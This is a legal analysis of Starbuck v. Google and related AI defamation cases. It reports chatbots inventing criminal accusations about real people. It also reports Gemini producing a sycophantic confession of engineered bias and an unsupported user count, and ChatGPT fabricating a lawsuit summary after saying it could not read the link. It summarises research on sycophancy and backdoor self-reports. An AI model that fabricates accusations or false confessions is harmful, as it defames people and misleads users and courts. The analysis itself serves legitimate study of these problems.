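Evidence of provocation would also help Google indirectly. Few strangers are likely to have seen the accusations if they appeared only after pages of leading questions, but many may have if they appeared in answer to a request for a biography. Starbuck also has to show that other people read the particular outputs for which he seeks damages, and an accusation that he drew out in one chat may never have appeared in quite that form in anyone else's.

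### What the judge made of the argument

Adams considered manipulated prompts only in connection with two statements that Google's AI had generated about itself: that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users, and that Google had deliberately engineered a bias against people like him. Google asked her to disregard the second statement as the product of manipulative prompts. She declined because treating the prompts as faulty "would constitute an inference in favor of the moving party", Google. She also found it at least possible that the AI had produced the user figure "without being improperly manipulated by Starbuck".

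The judge did not rule that the prompts were fair, and she wrote that the circumstances behind the statement about bias could be revisited after discovery. Her opinion contains no finding on how anyone obtained the 22 outputs and no discussion of consent. The same rule about inferences would probably have defeated a request to assume that Starbuck had also manipulated the prompts that produced those outputs. She inferred, again only for the purposes of the motion, that he was not the only recipient of the outputs.

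The complaint also survived without the prompts. When Google objected that Starbuck had not described the circumstances in which other people received the outputs, Adams answered that requiring "such minutiae" would force plaintiffs to carry out discovery before discovery begins. That is a good reason to excuse Starbuck from describing strangers' conversations, which he can't see, but a weaker reason to excuse him from quoting his own prompts. Google can demand those prompts in discovery, and it may have its own records of any exchange that ran on its servers.

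## Can a chatbot's statements about itself count as evidence?

Starbuck relies on two answers that Gemini generated about itself. He uses its count of users to show publication and its statement about an engineered bias to show actual malice.

### The exchange of 9 September 2025

Both statements come from a series of answers that Starbuck dates to 9 September 2025 or soon after. In reply to a prompt that his lawyers don't quote, Gemini described its "specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information when prompted about Robby Starbuck". It also raised the possibility that it could be permanently shut down. The next quoted answer attributes the problem to "a deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people "with whom Google executives disagree politically".

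Gemini then stated that "approximately 2,843,917 unique users" had received false and defamatory information about Starbuck. It added that it had tried to flag the problem and that Google was refusing to fix it. A later answer, framed as a disclosure that might expose the company, gave Google's motive as silencing a critic of its "censorship policies". The complaint doesn't show whether all these statements came from one conversation.

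The number is oddly exact for something labelled approximate, and its date is inconsistent. The complaint's introduction gives it as the total on 22 October, the day Starbuck's lawyers filed, but the complaint's chronology dates it to 9 September. If Gemini was still spreading the falsehoods, as they allege, a working counter would have risen between those dates. Four of the 22 outputs date from October, so a count made on 9 September could not include anyone who received them.

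### Why the judge did not disregard the statements

Google's lawyers objected that Starbuck was being inconsistent. He argues in most of his complaint that Google's AI routinely misrepresents the truth about him, but then asks the court to rely on the AI's output for the number of users.

Adams answered that Google was in effect asking her to infer that the AI's statements were never true, and she could not draw that inference against Starbuck at this stage. She had no definite information about what Google's AI can do, so it was possible that it tracks the users it answers and had counted its fabrications correctly. She declined to find the allegation "so totally incredible as to be disregarded". She called the 2.8 million figure the "necessary link" in her reasoning on publication, because if that many people had received something false about Starbuck, she could infer that some of them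 had received the 22 outputs.

Adams treated the statement about bias in the same way. She reasoned that Google's AI might be able to "review and understand its own programming and design", might therefore know that Google had engineered it to defame people like Starbuck, and might have reported that accurately. If so, Google would have intended to hurt his reputation, which is more than recklessness. She called the theory "sensational" but would not reject it before discovery.

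Her answer addresses only the crudest form of Google's objection. One can doubt the user count and still accept that chatbots sometimes generate true sentences. Starbuck himself says Google's AI made up the accusations without any source, and his complaint identifies no source for the count either. The complaint's factual allegation is that Gemini generated a sentence containing a number. Concluding that the sentence is true requires a further inference, which Adams could have rejected as unreasonable.

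Still, Google was in a weak position to argue this point, because whether Gemini can read usage records is a factual question about Google's systems, and discovery is meant to settle such questions.

Commentators have been more skeptical than Adams had to be. On the day Starbuck sued, Eugene Volokh wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy that the supposed admissions were "red herrings". He did not think an AI's statements about the facts or the law were admissions by its maker, or even evidence. On that view, Gemma's answer of 14 August, which named Google as the party likely to be legally responsible for defaming Starbuck, would not be evidence either. In September 2026 Calvert, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, repeated the judge's description of this way of proving actual malice as "sensational".

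### What Gemini could have known

A chatbot's answer can draw on a short list of things, and engineers can check each of them:

| What the model can draw on | Could it supply the user count? | Could it reveal an engineered bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights | No, because training ended before the conversations it would have to count | Perhaps a trained tendency, but not normally who wanted it or why |
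| Its standing instructions | Only if Google had written the figure there | Yes, if they told it to disparage certain people |
| The conversation so far | Only if the user had supplied the figure | No, only the user's suspicions and the model's earlier answers |
| Connected tools, such as web search | Yes, if one of them could read usage logs | Yes, if one of them could read Google's internal records |

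A model's weights determine which words it generates, but it can't read them the way a programmer reads code. The weights reflect the text the model was trained on, which for a model like Gemini would include years of public argument over whether Google is biased against conservatives. Gemini could therefore generate a fluent accusation of political bias without any inside information.

It is harder to see how Gemini could have based the user count on real data. It would have needed access to other people's conversations and a way to find the ones about Starbuck, judge whether each answer was false, and avoid counting anyone twice. Google would have little reason to give a public chatbot that access, which would be a serious privacy risk, and nothing in the complaint suggests that it did. Gemini's statement that it had tried to alert Google has the same weakness, because Gemini would have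 needed a way to send alerts.

Chatbots sometimes reveal real instructions. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, got it to display an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that an employee had added it. Grok could reproduce the instruction because it was part of the text the model was processing. Starbuck's complaint quotes Gemini's general description of Google's motives, but no comparable instruction.

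The complaint also describes a case in which, by Starbuck's account, a chatbot gave a partly false answer about its own errors. In December 2023, Starbuck asked Bard whether it had ever lied about him. Bard answered that it had done so since October, and that Google had "acknowledged the error and apologized to Starbuck". He says Google never apologized.

### Why chatbots confess

Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a user challenges an answer by writing "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One model, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of the questions. Newer chatbots still had this tendency in 2025. That April, OpenAI withdrew an update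 to ChatGPT because it made the chatbot too flattering and agreeable.

A user who accuses a chatbot of lying, then asks whether it lied deliberately and how many people were affected, gives it a story to continue. The answers quoted in the complaint fit that pattern, first describing a fault, then a plot, and finally reading like a whistleblower's account. Without the prompts, readers can't tell how much of this the user suggested.

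That Privacy Guy's *I asked Google's AI who threatens the world* describes a confession with a different political slant. When the blogger questioned Google's AI about its answers on world leaders, it described their overall effect as "structurally protective of Donald Trump". The blogger concedes that readers can't trust any of this, because a model under pressure will produce whatever admission seems likely to please. This is one person's anecdote, but it is awkward for Starbuck because it is much more plausible that each user got a confession to the bias that user suspected than that Google built a model that protects Trump and defames conservative activists.

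### What research has found about models' self-knowledge

The judge's suggestion that a model might understand its own design isn't absurd. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao, Soto and colleagues (2025) gave models extra training on examples of a behavior without describing it. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on multiple-choice questions in which the chosen answer was always the riskier option. When they asked the model about itself, it used words such as "bold". Another model, which they had trained to write code with security flaws, generated "The code I write is insecure."

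They also tested backdoors, behaviors that appear only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. Models could sometimes report having a backdoor, but by default they could not state the trigger.

So if Google had trained Gemini to disparage conservatives, Gemini might be able to report that tendency. But these experiments concern a model's behavior, while Gemini's statement was about what Google's executives wanted. A model trained on slanted examples would behave in much the same way whether its developers chose them on purpose or by accident.

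Other studies from 2025, the year Gemini generated its statements, found that models' accounts of themselves are often inaccurate. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it generated the standard explanation taught in schools, which involves carrying the one and didn't match its own calculation.

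*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) compared 21 models' answers to questions about sentences with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. If a model had special access to its own workings, its answers should have predicted its own probabilities better than they predicted a very similar model's. The researchers found no evidence of this.

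A later experiment had a more mixed result. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) planted the internal pattern for a concept in a model's activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time at the most favorable setting. But it almost never reported a planted concept when there was none, so its reports had some value as evidence.

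In all these experiments, the researchers could check the model's report because they had either trained the behavior themselves or measured the model's internal activity. Starbuck has no comparable check yet. The research also bears only on the alleged bias, because a model's ability to report its own tendencies doesn't enable it to report how many people used it last month.

### Is 2.8 million users a plausible number?

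Starbuck's lawyers cite a statement by Google's chief executive in 2025 that the Gemini app had more than 400 million monthly active users. Dividing the two figures gives

2,843,917 ÷ 400,000,000 ≈ 0.0071, or about 0.7%.

That is one user in 141, which seems high for an activist known mainly in the United States, since each of these people would have had to ask something that brought up his name and get a false answer. If half the answers about him were false, about 5.7 million people, or one monthly user in 70, would have had to receive answers about him.

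This is only a rough check, because the two figures measure different things. The 400 million is a monthly total for one app. Gemini's figure has no start date and might cover two years, during which many more than 400 million people could have used the app, so the true share could be well below 0.7%. It is also unclear whether the figure includes Bard or Gemma. If the count began in October 2023, when Bard's falsehoods started according to Bard's own output, the figure would mean about 4,000 new recipients a day for nearly two years, which would be surprising but not impossible. Even so, a plausible result wouldn't show that the figure is accurate, since one invented to sound believable would pass the same test.

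### Records and tests that could settle the claims

Google could check the user count against its server logs. It could search stored conversations for Starbuck's name, have people judge a random sample of the answers, and estimate how many accounts received something false. It could also show which tools Gemini had on 9 September. If none of them gave it access to the logs, the count was a guess, even if the real total turned out to be similar.

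Old logs may be incomplete. By default, Google deletes a user's Gemini activity after 18 months, so ordinary records from before February 2024 would have been gone by 31 July 2025, when Starbuck's lawyers sent their first legal notice. Conversations from the weeks of the 22 outputs should be easier to recover if Google preserved them once it expected a lawsuit. Google would have no logs from copies of Gemma that developers ran on their own machines.

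The most useful documents for testing the claim of engineered bias are Gemini's standing instructions from that day, the examples and rating guidelines Google used in training, and employees' messages about them. An instruction to disparage conservatives would be powerful evidence, and Starbuck would hardly need Gemini's statement. Finding no sign of bias in these documents would weaken the claim that someone at Google deliberately biased Gemini, though the model could still have picked up a slant from the ordinary text it learned from.

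Either side could also run the same prompts with other names. Starbuck's complaint makes only one such comparison, in which Bard refused to argue for executing Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. A proper test would use the model versions from August to October 2025 and the names of dozens of people across the political spectrum with similar amounts of press coverage. Testers would run each prompt many times, using a new chat each time, and the people scoring the answers would not know what the test was for.

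The test needs to repeat each question because a model's answers vary by chance. Suppose a model produced an accusation of crime in 30 of 100 chats about a conservative activist and 10 of 100 about a progressive one. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, but the gap could still reflect something peculiar to those two people, so the test also needs many names. Even a consistent difference between conservatives and progressives would show only that the model was biased, not why, and the cause could be the balance of its training text.

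The simplest way to test the confession would be to change the name in the questions. An expert could put the accusing questions of 9 September to the same model with a Democratic senator's name in place of Starbuck's, and then with the name of someone who doesn't exist. If Gemini generated a confession to a plot against each of them, with a seven-digit number of victims each time, a jury would have no reason to believe what it generated about Starbuck.

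### How a court might treat the statements later

At summary judgment, Starbuck will need evidence that a court could admit at trial. The 22 outputs should raise few difficulties, because he offers them as the defamatory words and maintains that they are false. However, he wants the court to accept Gemini's statements about itself as true.

That normally raises the rule against hearsay, which generally keeps out statements made outside court when a party offers them as proof that what they say is true. The usual reason is that the other side can't cross-examine the speaker. But under Delaware's rules of evidence, as under the federal ones, only a person's statement can be hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a marker the Google Earth program had automatically placed on a satellite image and labelled with coordinates was not hearsay, because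 no person had made the assertion. A marker that someone places and labels by hand would be hearsay.

A chatbot's answer fits the reasoning in *Lizarraga-Tirado* less well than a map coordinate does, because the answer depends on what the user typed and on text that people wrote. Bloomberg Law's *When AI Prompts Are Evidence, Should Old Rules Apply?* (2025), an analysis prompted by Starbuck's suit against Meta, describes such output as content that "feels authored, although no human wrote it". If a court follows *Lizarraga-Tirado*, the hearsay rule won't exclude Gemini's statements.

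Starbuck might prefer to present the statements as Google's own, because a plaintiff can use a defendant's statements against it, including those of its employees and agents on matters within their work. He could argue that if Google is responsible for Gemini's words when they defame him, it should also be bound by them when they incriminate Google. The argument has some appeal, but a publisher can be responsible for a statement without vouching for it. A newspaper may be liable for printing a defamatory letter, for example, but the letter would not be treated as the newspaper's own admission.

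Starbuck would also have to authenticate the statements, which means offering enough evidence that they are what he claims. He could have whoever typed the prompts testify that Gemini generated the words, and Google's logs could confirm the exchange. Google could insist that the jury see the rest of the conversation.

Showing that the words are accurate is much harder. Under the rules, a party can do this for the output of a process or system by describing the process and showing that it "produces an accurate result". The appeals court in *Lizarraga-Tirado* likewise treated a machine's possible errors as a matter for authentication. In August 2025, the federal judiciary published for comment a proposed rule that would go further and hold some machine-generated evidence to the reliability standard for expert witnesses. The rule would not bind Delaware's courts, though their judges already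 apply a similar standard to human experts.

Google's objection would be far stronger at that stage, because Starbuck would have to persuade a judge that Gemini's answers of 9 September were reliable even though his lawsuit rests on the claim that Gemini fabricates facts about him.

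## How had earlier AI defamation suits ended?

By the time Starbuck sued Google in October 2025, one AI defamation case had ended in a judgment for the AI company, and he had settled his own suit against Meta. The Wall Street Journal reported at the time that no US court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot. That still appears to be true in early December 2026.

Google relied heavily on the judgment in *Walters v. OpenAI*. Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that won that case, also represents Google in Delaware. Wilson Sonsini (2025) describes *Walters* as the first case to accuse a generative AI company of defamation over an AI output.

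### ChatGPT's summary of a lawsuit

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio programs and calls himself "the loudest voice in America fighting for gun rights". He was a media spokesperson for the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF), a gun rights group. In 2023, SAF was suing Bob Ferguson, then attorney general of Washington state, accusing him of harassing the group over its political views. Walters was not a party to the lawsuit, which did not involve embezzlement.

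On 3 May 2023, Frederick Riehl, who edited the gun rights website AmmoLand.com and sat on SAF's board, asked ChatGPT for help with the case. He already had a press release and a copy of SAF's complaint. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), he first pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. He then gave ChatGPT only a link to the complaint, and it replied that it had no internet connection and could not read it.

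Riehl kept trying, and ChatGPT eventually generated a summary anyway. It described a complaint against Walters, "who is accused of defrauding and embezzling funds from the SAF" (Ballard Spahr, 2024), and listed him as SAF's treasurer and chief financial officer. The model could summarize the complaint when the prompt included its text, but the link gave it little more than a web address, and it made up the rest. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the story was false, and he never published it.

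### The refusal to dismiss in January 2024

Walters sued OpenAI in June 2023 in Gwinnett County, Georgia. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, which sent it back, and on 1 November OpenAI asked the county court to dismiss it. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* lists three arguments OpenAI made: that Riehl did not and could not understand the statement as defamatory, that ChatGPT's output is not publication, and that Walters was a public figure who could not show actual malice.

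On 11 January 2024, Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County Superior Court refused to dismiss Walters's amended complaint. Her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* is only a few sentences long and gives no reasons. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*, Eugene Volokh presumed that she agreed with much of what Walters had argued in response to the motion.

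Sixteen months later, with the evidence in, the same judge ruled against Walters on every major issue.

### The judgment for OpenAI

OpenAI asked for summary judgment in November 2024, and Cason granted it on 19 May 2025. She gave three grounds, each sufficient on its own.

One reason was that the output had no defamatory meaning. Georgia law requires a statement that people could reasonably understand as "describing actual facts about the plaintiff". Cason considered how a reasonable reader in Riehl's unusual position would have understood the output. ChatGPT had just warned him that it couldn't open the link and that its knowledge ended before SAF filed the lawsuit. OpenAI's terms of use warned of incorrect output, and Riehl testified that he had received "flat-out fictional responses" before. An expert for OpenAI found "clear warnings, contradictions and other red flags" in the output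 itself, ABA Journal reported. Cason held that a reasonable user who knew all this would not have taken the accusation as fact without checking it.

She also relied on Riehl's admission that he knew the output was false. In the Delaware case, Google's lawyers presented these points as two tests, an objective one about what a reasonable reader would think and a subjective one about what the actual reader believed. The subjective test would be very useful to AI companies because a claim would fail if the reader doubted the false accusation. Adams found that Delaware law does not require proof that the recipient believed the statement.

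Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* reports that Cason also found no publication, because Riehl never passed the story on. This is probably a mistake, because the output reached someone other than Walters as soon as Riehl read it, and Loeb & Loeb's account of the grounds includes no such finding.

Cason next ruled that Walters had not shown fault, even under the easier standard of negligence. Walters had no evidence of what precautions a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would take, or that OpenAI had failed to take them. OpenAI's expert, Dr. White, called its efforts to reduce hallucinations industry-leading, and Walters did not rebut that testimony.

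He mainly argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would sometimes make things up. Cason replied that this would be strict liability, which would make developers of language models liable for every mistaken output, no matter how careful they had been.

That is a good answer to a general argument about hallucinations, but it doesn't settle what a careful company should do once someone reports a particular false accusation. Walters never asked OpenAI to correct or retract anything.

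Cason also found that Walters was at least a limited-purpose public figure, meaning a public figure on the subjects he has chosen to debate publicly. By his own account, his program drew 1.2 million listeners for each 15-minute segment, so he had ample means to answer a falsehood. As a public figure, he had to prove actual malice, and he could not, because he had failed to prove even negligence.

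The last ground was damages. Walters conceded under oath that the output had not harmed him and that he wasn't seeking compensation for actual harm. Georgia law also barred punitive damages because he had not asked for a retraction. He argued that the court should presume harm because the output included a criminal accusation against him, but Cason held that his admission rebutted the presumption.

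### How much *Walters* helps Google

The ruling was the first of its kind, and Wilson Sonsini called it "precedent-setting", but it came from a trial court, whose decisions don't bind judges in other states. Adams could still have followed it, but she didn't find it persuasive, mainly because Cason had ruled on evidence gathered in discovery and the Delaware case had no such evidence yet.

The facts are also far apart:

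| | *Walters v. OpenAI* | *Starbuck v. Google* |
|---|---|---|
| Who read the false statements | One journalist, who testified | Other people, according to Starbuck, whom his complaint does not name |
| Warnings about errors | In evidence | Google says it gave them, but they are not yet in evidence |
| Complaints to the company | None | Posts on X and two legal notices before the 22 outputs |
| Harm | The plaintiff conceded there was none | The plaintiff estimates more than $15 million |

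Most of these differences favor Starbuck, though the first could hurt him. Walters could at least name the person who had read the accusation.

The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, called the suit "terrible" and thought it too weak to show much about when AI companies are liable. He added that if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, lawsuits of this kind will fail, since every major chatbot can carry one. If courts instead measure care by industry practice, he thought OpenAI would nearly always meet that standard because it largely sets the practice, while smaller developers might not.

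The disclaimer point is the more important one for Google. But Cason also relied on the fact that the chatbot had told Riehl it could not read the document, and that Riehl had the document himself. Someone who asks Gemini about a stranger and gets a fluent answer with links has much less reason to doubt it, even with a line of small print underneath.

### Starbuck's settlement with Meta

Starbuck filed his first AI lawsuit against Meta in April 2025, and it never produced a ruling like Cason's. He alleged that Meta's chatbot had repeatedly and falsely stated that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The same accusation appears in four of the 22 Google outputs. He sought $5 million from Meta, according to Attitude.

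The two sides settled that August. Starbuck agreed to consult with Meta's product policy team on reducing political bias and hallucinations in its AI, as Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim* reported. He and Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said in a joint statement that Meta had made "tremendous strides" on accuracy and bias since engaging with him, according to CNN's Clare Duffy in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor*. Meta did not disclose whether it had paid him. LGBTQ+ advocacy groups criticized the appointment.

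Starbuck's settlement with Meta set no precedent because no court decided whether Meta's chatbot had defamed him or whether Meta was at fault. The settlement is also weak evidence of how strong his claim was, since companies settle both weak and strong claims to save legal fees, avoid handing over internal documents or end bad publicity. Meta also got a prominent critic to praise its progress.

The agreement may still have affected what happened next, because it showed that a public figure could get something from a large AI company without proving actual malice. Also in August 2025, Starbuck sent Google his second legal notice, and 17 of the 22 outputs were generated.

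### A solar company that says it lost customers

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Isanti, Minnesota, has a more conventional kind of defamation claim. Late in 2024, its sales representatives noticed customers were canceling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, some customers explained that they had searched on Google and read that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices, though the government had never sued it.

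Wolf River attributes the story to AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's AI generates at the top of search results. It says none of the several sources Google cited contained the claim. The company and four of its officers, who were named in some of the summaries, sued Google in a Minnesota state court on 11 March 2025. PPC Land counted the case among at least six AI defamation suits filed in the United States within two years.

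Google then moved the case to federal court, where it is called *LTL LED LLC v. Google LLC*. No verdict or settlement appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

If the allegations are true, Wolf River can supply the evidence Walters lacked. The former customers can testify that they read the false statement, believed it and canceled because of it. Their testimony would cover publication, the reader's understanding and financial loss. Starbuck's losses are harder to trace. People who already dislike a political activist may think no worse of him after reading a chatbot's answer, and those who do rarely have a contract with him to cancel.

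The standard of fault is probably different too, because a private plaintiff usually has to prove only negligence, while Starbuck must prove actual malice. Google could argue that a business that advertises widely is a public figure in its own market, though being known to customers is very different from campaigning on national politics.

To prove negligence, Wolf River would still need evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, which Walters lacked. An expert might testify, for instance, that Google could have checked whether the linked pages mentioned a lawsuit before displaying the summary. That check seems more practical for a search summary with a few sources than for a chatbot answering from its weights.

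### A federal ruling against Google

On 14 September 2026, seven weeks after the Delaware decision, a federal judge in Illinois allowed most of another defamation claim over AI Overviews to proceed. The plaintiff, James Keene, had pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he worked for the FBI as a prison informant against a suspected serial killer, Larry Hall. His memoir became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

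Keene alleges that in May and June 2025, people who searched for "Jimmy Keene net worth" or "Is Jimmy Keene still alive" saw summaries stating that he was serving a life sentence, in one case for murdering three women. Google's AI may have confused him with Hall. Each summary cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statement. Keene complained three times, and he says Google apologized each time and blamed an AI error.

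Google cited *Walters* here as well. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes Judge Thomas Durkin, who called the situation "wholly distinct". Riehl had chosen to use a chatbot and had seen many signs that its answer was false. Someone who types a name into Google is "seeking factual information, not AI work product", and may never have asked for an AI answer.

Google also argued that users could check the linked page. Durkin thought the links made matters worse, because a citation suggests that the summary merely repeats facts from the source. As in Delaware, Google pointed to a disclaimer that the complaint did not mention. Keene's lawyers said no disclaimer had appeared in their test searches, and Durkin left that dispute for later.

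A German court went further and held Google responsible for false claims in an AI Overview. It rejected the same argument about links and called the summary "a self-contained statement", according to Connor, writing for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle. The court ordered Google to stop spreading the claims and pay 80% of the legal costs. Google said it would appeal.

Durkin's ruling weakens the view that Starbuck's suit survived only because of Delaware's lenient test, since Keene had to meet the stricter federal one. But Keene's case was easier to plead. He alleged that family, friends and acquaintances had seen two of the summaries, so he didn't need an AI's own count of its users. Durkin's distinction between searching and using a chatbot also only partly supports Starbuck, because people who open the Gemini app or AI Studio know they are using AI.

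Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a blog report on the filing, says he is a limited public figure and must prove actual malice, as Starbuck must. He now alleges that Google's AI repeated the claim about a life sentence in June 2026, about a year after his first complaints, and that it called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September. Keene asks for at least $2.5 million on the first page of the complaint but "$250.000.000", with periods instead of commas, in a later passage. Google had not responded by the next day, when Bot Mutiny published its report.

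## Did the statements reach anyone else, and did they do harm?

Google's lawyers argued that Starbuck had not pleaded publication, because his complaint doesn't identify who received any of the 22 outputs or how they came to see them. They added in their brief, as Brittain reported, that the lawsuit "fails to name a single person who was actually misled". The complaint names no recipient, but Adams concluded that Starbuck didn't need to name one at this stage. Whether anyone had to be misled is a separate legal question, and Adams concluded that this wasn't required either.

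### The people in the complaint

Starbuck mentions five sets of recipients other than himself:

| Alleged recipient | What they received | What the complaint leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| His children and colleagues | The 22 outputs, without saying which | Names, dates, and whether they asked the questions themselves |
| A member of a mothers' group | A "biography" that mentioned assault allegations | Her name, the date and the Google product |
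| A stranger | A claim that he took part in the 6 January riot | The stranger's name, the date and the Google product |
| A "third party" who typed queries on 15 August 2025 | Gemma's stories about an ex-wife and other women | The person's identity and any connection to Starbuck |
| 2,843,917 users, by Gemini's count | Something false about him | Everything except the number |

Starbuck gives the most detail about the mothers' group. A woman approached him and asked what she called an "embarrassing question", whether "all those women" had really accused him. Her group had been discussing whether to support his business causes, and one member had pulled up the biography. He may never have met the person who got that answer from Google. He told the woman the allegations were false and showed her on his phone that other companies' AI didn't produce them. He doesn't say what the group decided,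 although a refusal because of the biography would be evidence of lost business.

Both this conversation and the one with the stranger took place in 2025, before Starbuck sued on 22 October. The first of the 22 outputs dates from 14 August, so if either conversation took place in the spring, it would suggest that Google's AI had defamed him to somebody, but not through any of the statements he is suing over.

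Starbuck introduces these episodes by alleging that Gemma published the statements. But Gemma is a developer tool, and a mothers' group had little reason to open it. The biography more likely came from Gemini or from an AI summary in Google's search results, though the complaint doesn't mention such summaries.

If Starbuck showed his children and colleagues the accusations in his own chats, courts wouldn't ordinarily hold Google responsible for that communication. But Adams read the complaint as alleging that they had been using Google's AI themselves.

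Starbuck connects only one outsider to a particular day's answers, the person who typed the queries of 15 August. Those answers match one of the 22 outputs, the claim that he had abused several women, including an ex-wife. This looks like his most direct allegation of publication, provided the person wasn't testing Gemma on his behalf, but Adams doesn't mention it when she discusses publication.

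### Why the judge found this enough

Adams reasoned that either Starbuck alone had received the outputs or other people had too. She had accepted Gemini's count of users as possibly true, which let her infer that other people had received them.

The count of 2.8 million false answers covers only "some falsehood" about Starbuck, so it is doubtful evidence that the 22 outputs reached anyone else. Adams treated the case as one of mass publication and objected that Google's approach would force plaintiffs to describe how each of thousands or millions of readers had come across a statement. She cited a federal appeals decision that someone defamed in a circulated periodical need not allege that anybody read the article. But every copy of a newspaper contains the same words, so evidence that the paper circulated is also evidence that those words did. A chatbot composes a new answer each time, so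 the 2.8 million false answers might include a given story often, rarely or never.

Her inference is therefore stronger for some outputs than for others. Claims about the Capitol riot and sexual misconduct recur throughout the complaint, in answers from both Gemma and Gemini, and the two people who approached Starbuck had apparently heard versions of them. The story about a shooting over a parking space, which included a named victim and an exact date, appears only once, on 17 October, so there is much less reason to think a stranger received it.

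Adams had to infer less about the two people who approached Starbuck. They had told him what Google's AI generated, which was enough to plead publication of whatever statements they had received. Google cited no case requiring a plaintiff to name the recipients, and other judges had accepted vaguer descriptions. In 2005, a Delaware judge let a claim proceed on an allegation that "members of the community" had received the statements. In 2003, a federal judge in Delaware accepted "peers and the general community at large" as a description of the recipients, while conceding that it was "less than specific".

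On this point, Google relied mainly on one of Adams's own earlier decisions. In *Schweitzer v. LCR Capital Partners, LLC*, Adams (2020) dismissed an investment company's defamation claim against its former chief financial officer, Scott Schweitzer. Schweitzer had sued the company over his employment agreement, and it countersued, alleging that he had given false information to "one or more third parties" about unlawful conduct in running its affairs. The company alleged no facts showing, "even generally", to whom he had made the statement, how those people had understood it or what effect it had. Adams wrote that affirmatively stating the elements of a claim is no substitute for alleging facts.

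Starbuck's complaint quotes and dates the statements and describes two conversations with people who had heard such things, so Adams had good reason to treat it differently. But the difference is smaller than the complaint's length suggests when it comes to who received the 22 outputs. Apart from Gemini's count, Starbuck mostly has a general description of the recipients, "children and colleagues", which seems to be all that *Schweitzer* requires.

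### Does a reader have to believe it?

Adams held that Delaware law does not require a recipient to believe the statement, citing *Feldman v. Marks* (Brennan, 2024), a ruling by another judge of the same court. Google's objection that nobody was "actually misled" depends on such a requirement.

Howard Marks sold his shares in LRN, an ethics training and advice company, about a year before another firm bought it at a much higher price. In a court filing, he accused LRN's directors of cheating him. He later acknowledged that part of the filing was wrong, but still sent it to the *Financial Times*. When the directors sued, Marks argued that they had to specify exactly who had read the statement and how those readers had understood it. Brennan held that the directors had to prove only that a third party "would understand" the statement as defamatory, and she ruled in their favor on liability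 without a trial.

Brennan was writing about what a statement means, not whether readers believe it. A person can understand that an accusation of rape is damaging and still think it false. But if a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that an actual reader understood the insult, it would be strange to require proof that the reader believed it. *Feldman* is less useful to Starbuck on the question of who received the outputs, because everyone in that case knew that Marks had sent his filing to a newspaper.

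Adams added that some readers may have believed Google's AI. The two people who approached Starbuck raised the accusations with him, which suggests that they hadn't dismissed them at once. According to Starbuck, the stranger said he believed the accusation about the riot.

That left the objective half of the test Google took from *Walters*, whether a reasonable reader could have taken the output as fact. Adams found nothing in *Walters*, a Georgia ruling issued after discovery, to suggest that a complaint must detail how a recipient came to read a statement.

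### Finding the witnesses

At the hearing on 3 March 2026, Starbuck's lawyer Krista Baughman acknowledged that someone would eventually have to ask for the two people's names and question them under oath. "I do think that's probably our problem at that stage," she said. Adams called the difficulty "potentially significant" and wrote in another footnote that Starbuck may find it hard to show that third parties received the statements.

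Starbuck can't easily solve this problem by testifying himself. If he told a jury that a stranger had mentioned reading about 6 January on Google's AI, and offered this as proof that the stranger had read it there, Google could object that it was hearsay. The woman from the mothers' group may be fairly easy to trace, and she could identify the member who found the biography. The stranger could be impossible to find unless Starbuck took his name.

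Even a willing witness may not remember the exact words. A screenshot or saved chat would be much better evidence, but Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months by default. A conversation from the spring of 2025 could have disappeared by the end of 2026 if neither the user nor Google preserved it.

Starbuck's children and colleagues are easier to find, but a jury might discount testimony from people who live or work with him. Google's records could be his best source, because they might identify strangers who asked about him between August and October 2025.

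### Google's warnings

Google also argued that it warns users about the accuracy of its AI, so no reasonable person could rely on the outputs. The Gemini app, for example, displays a notice that it can make mistakes and that users should double-check its answers. An earlier version of the notice specifically mentioned inaccurate information about people.

Google presented its argument about warnings as one about publication, which is odd because a reader receives a statement whether or not it comes with a warning. A warning affects whether the reader would take the statement as fact, and the Georgia judge in *Walters* considered ChatGPT's warnings on that question.

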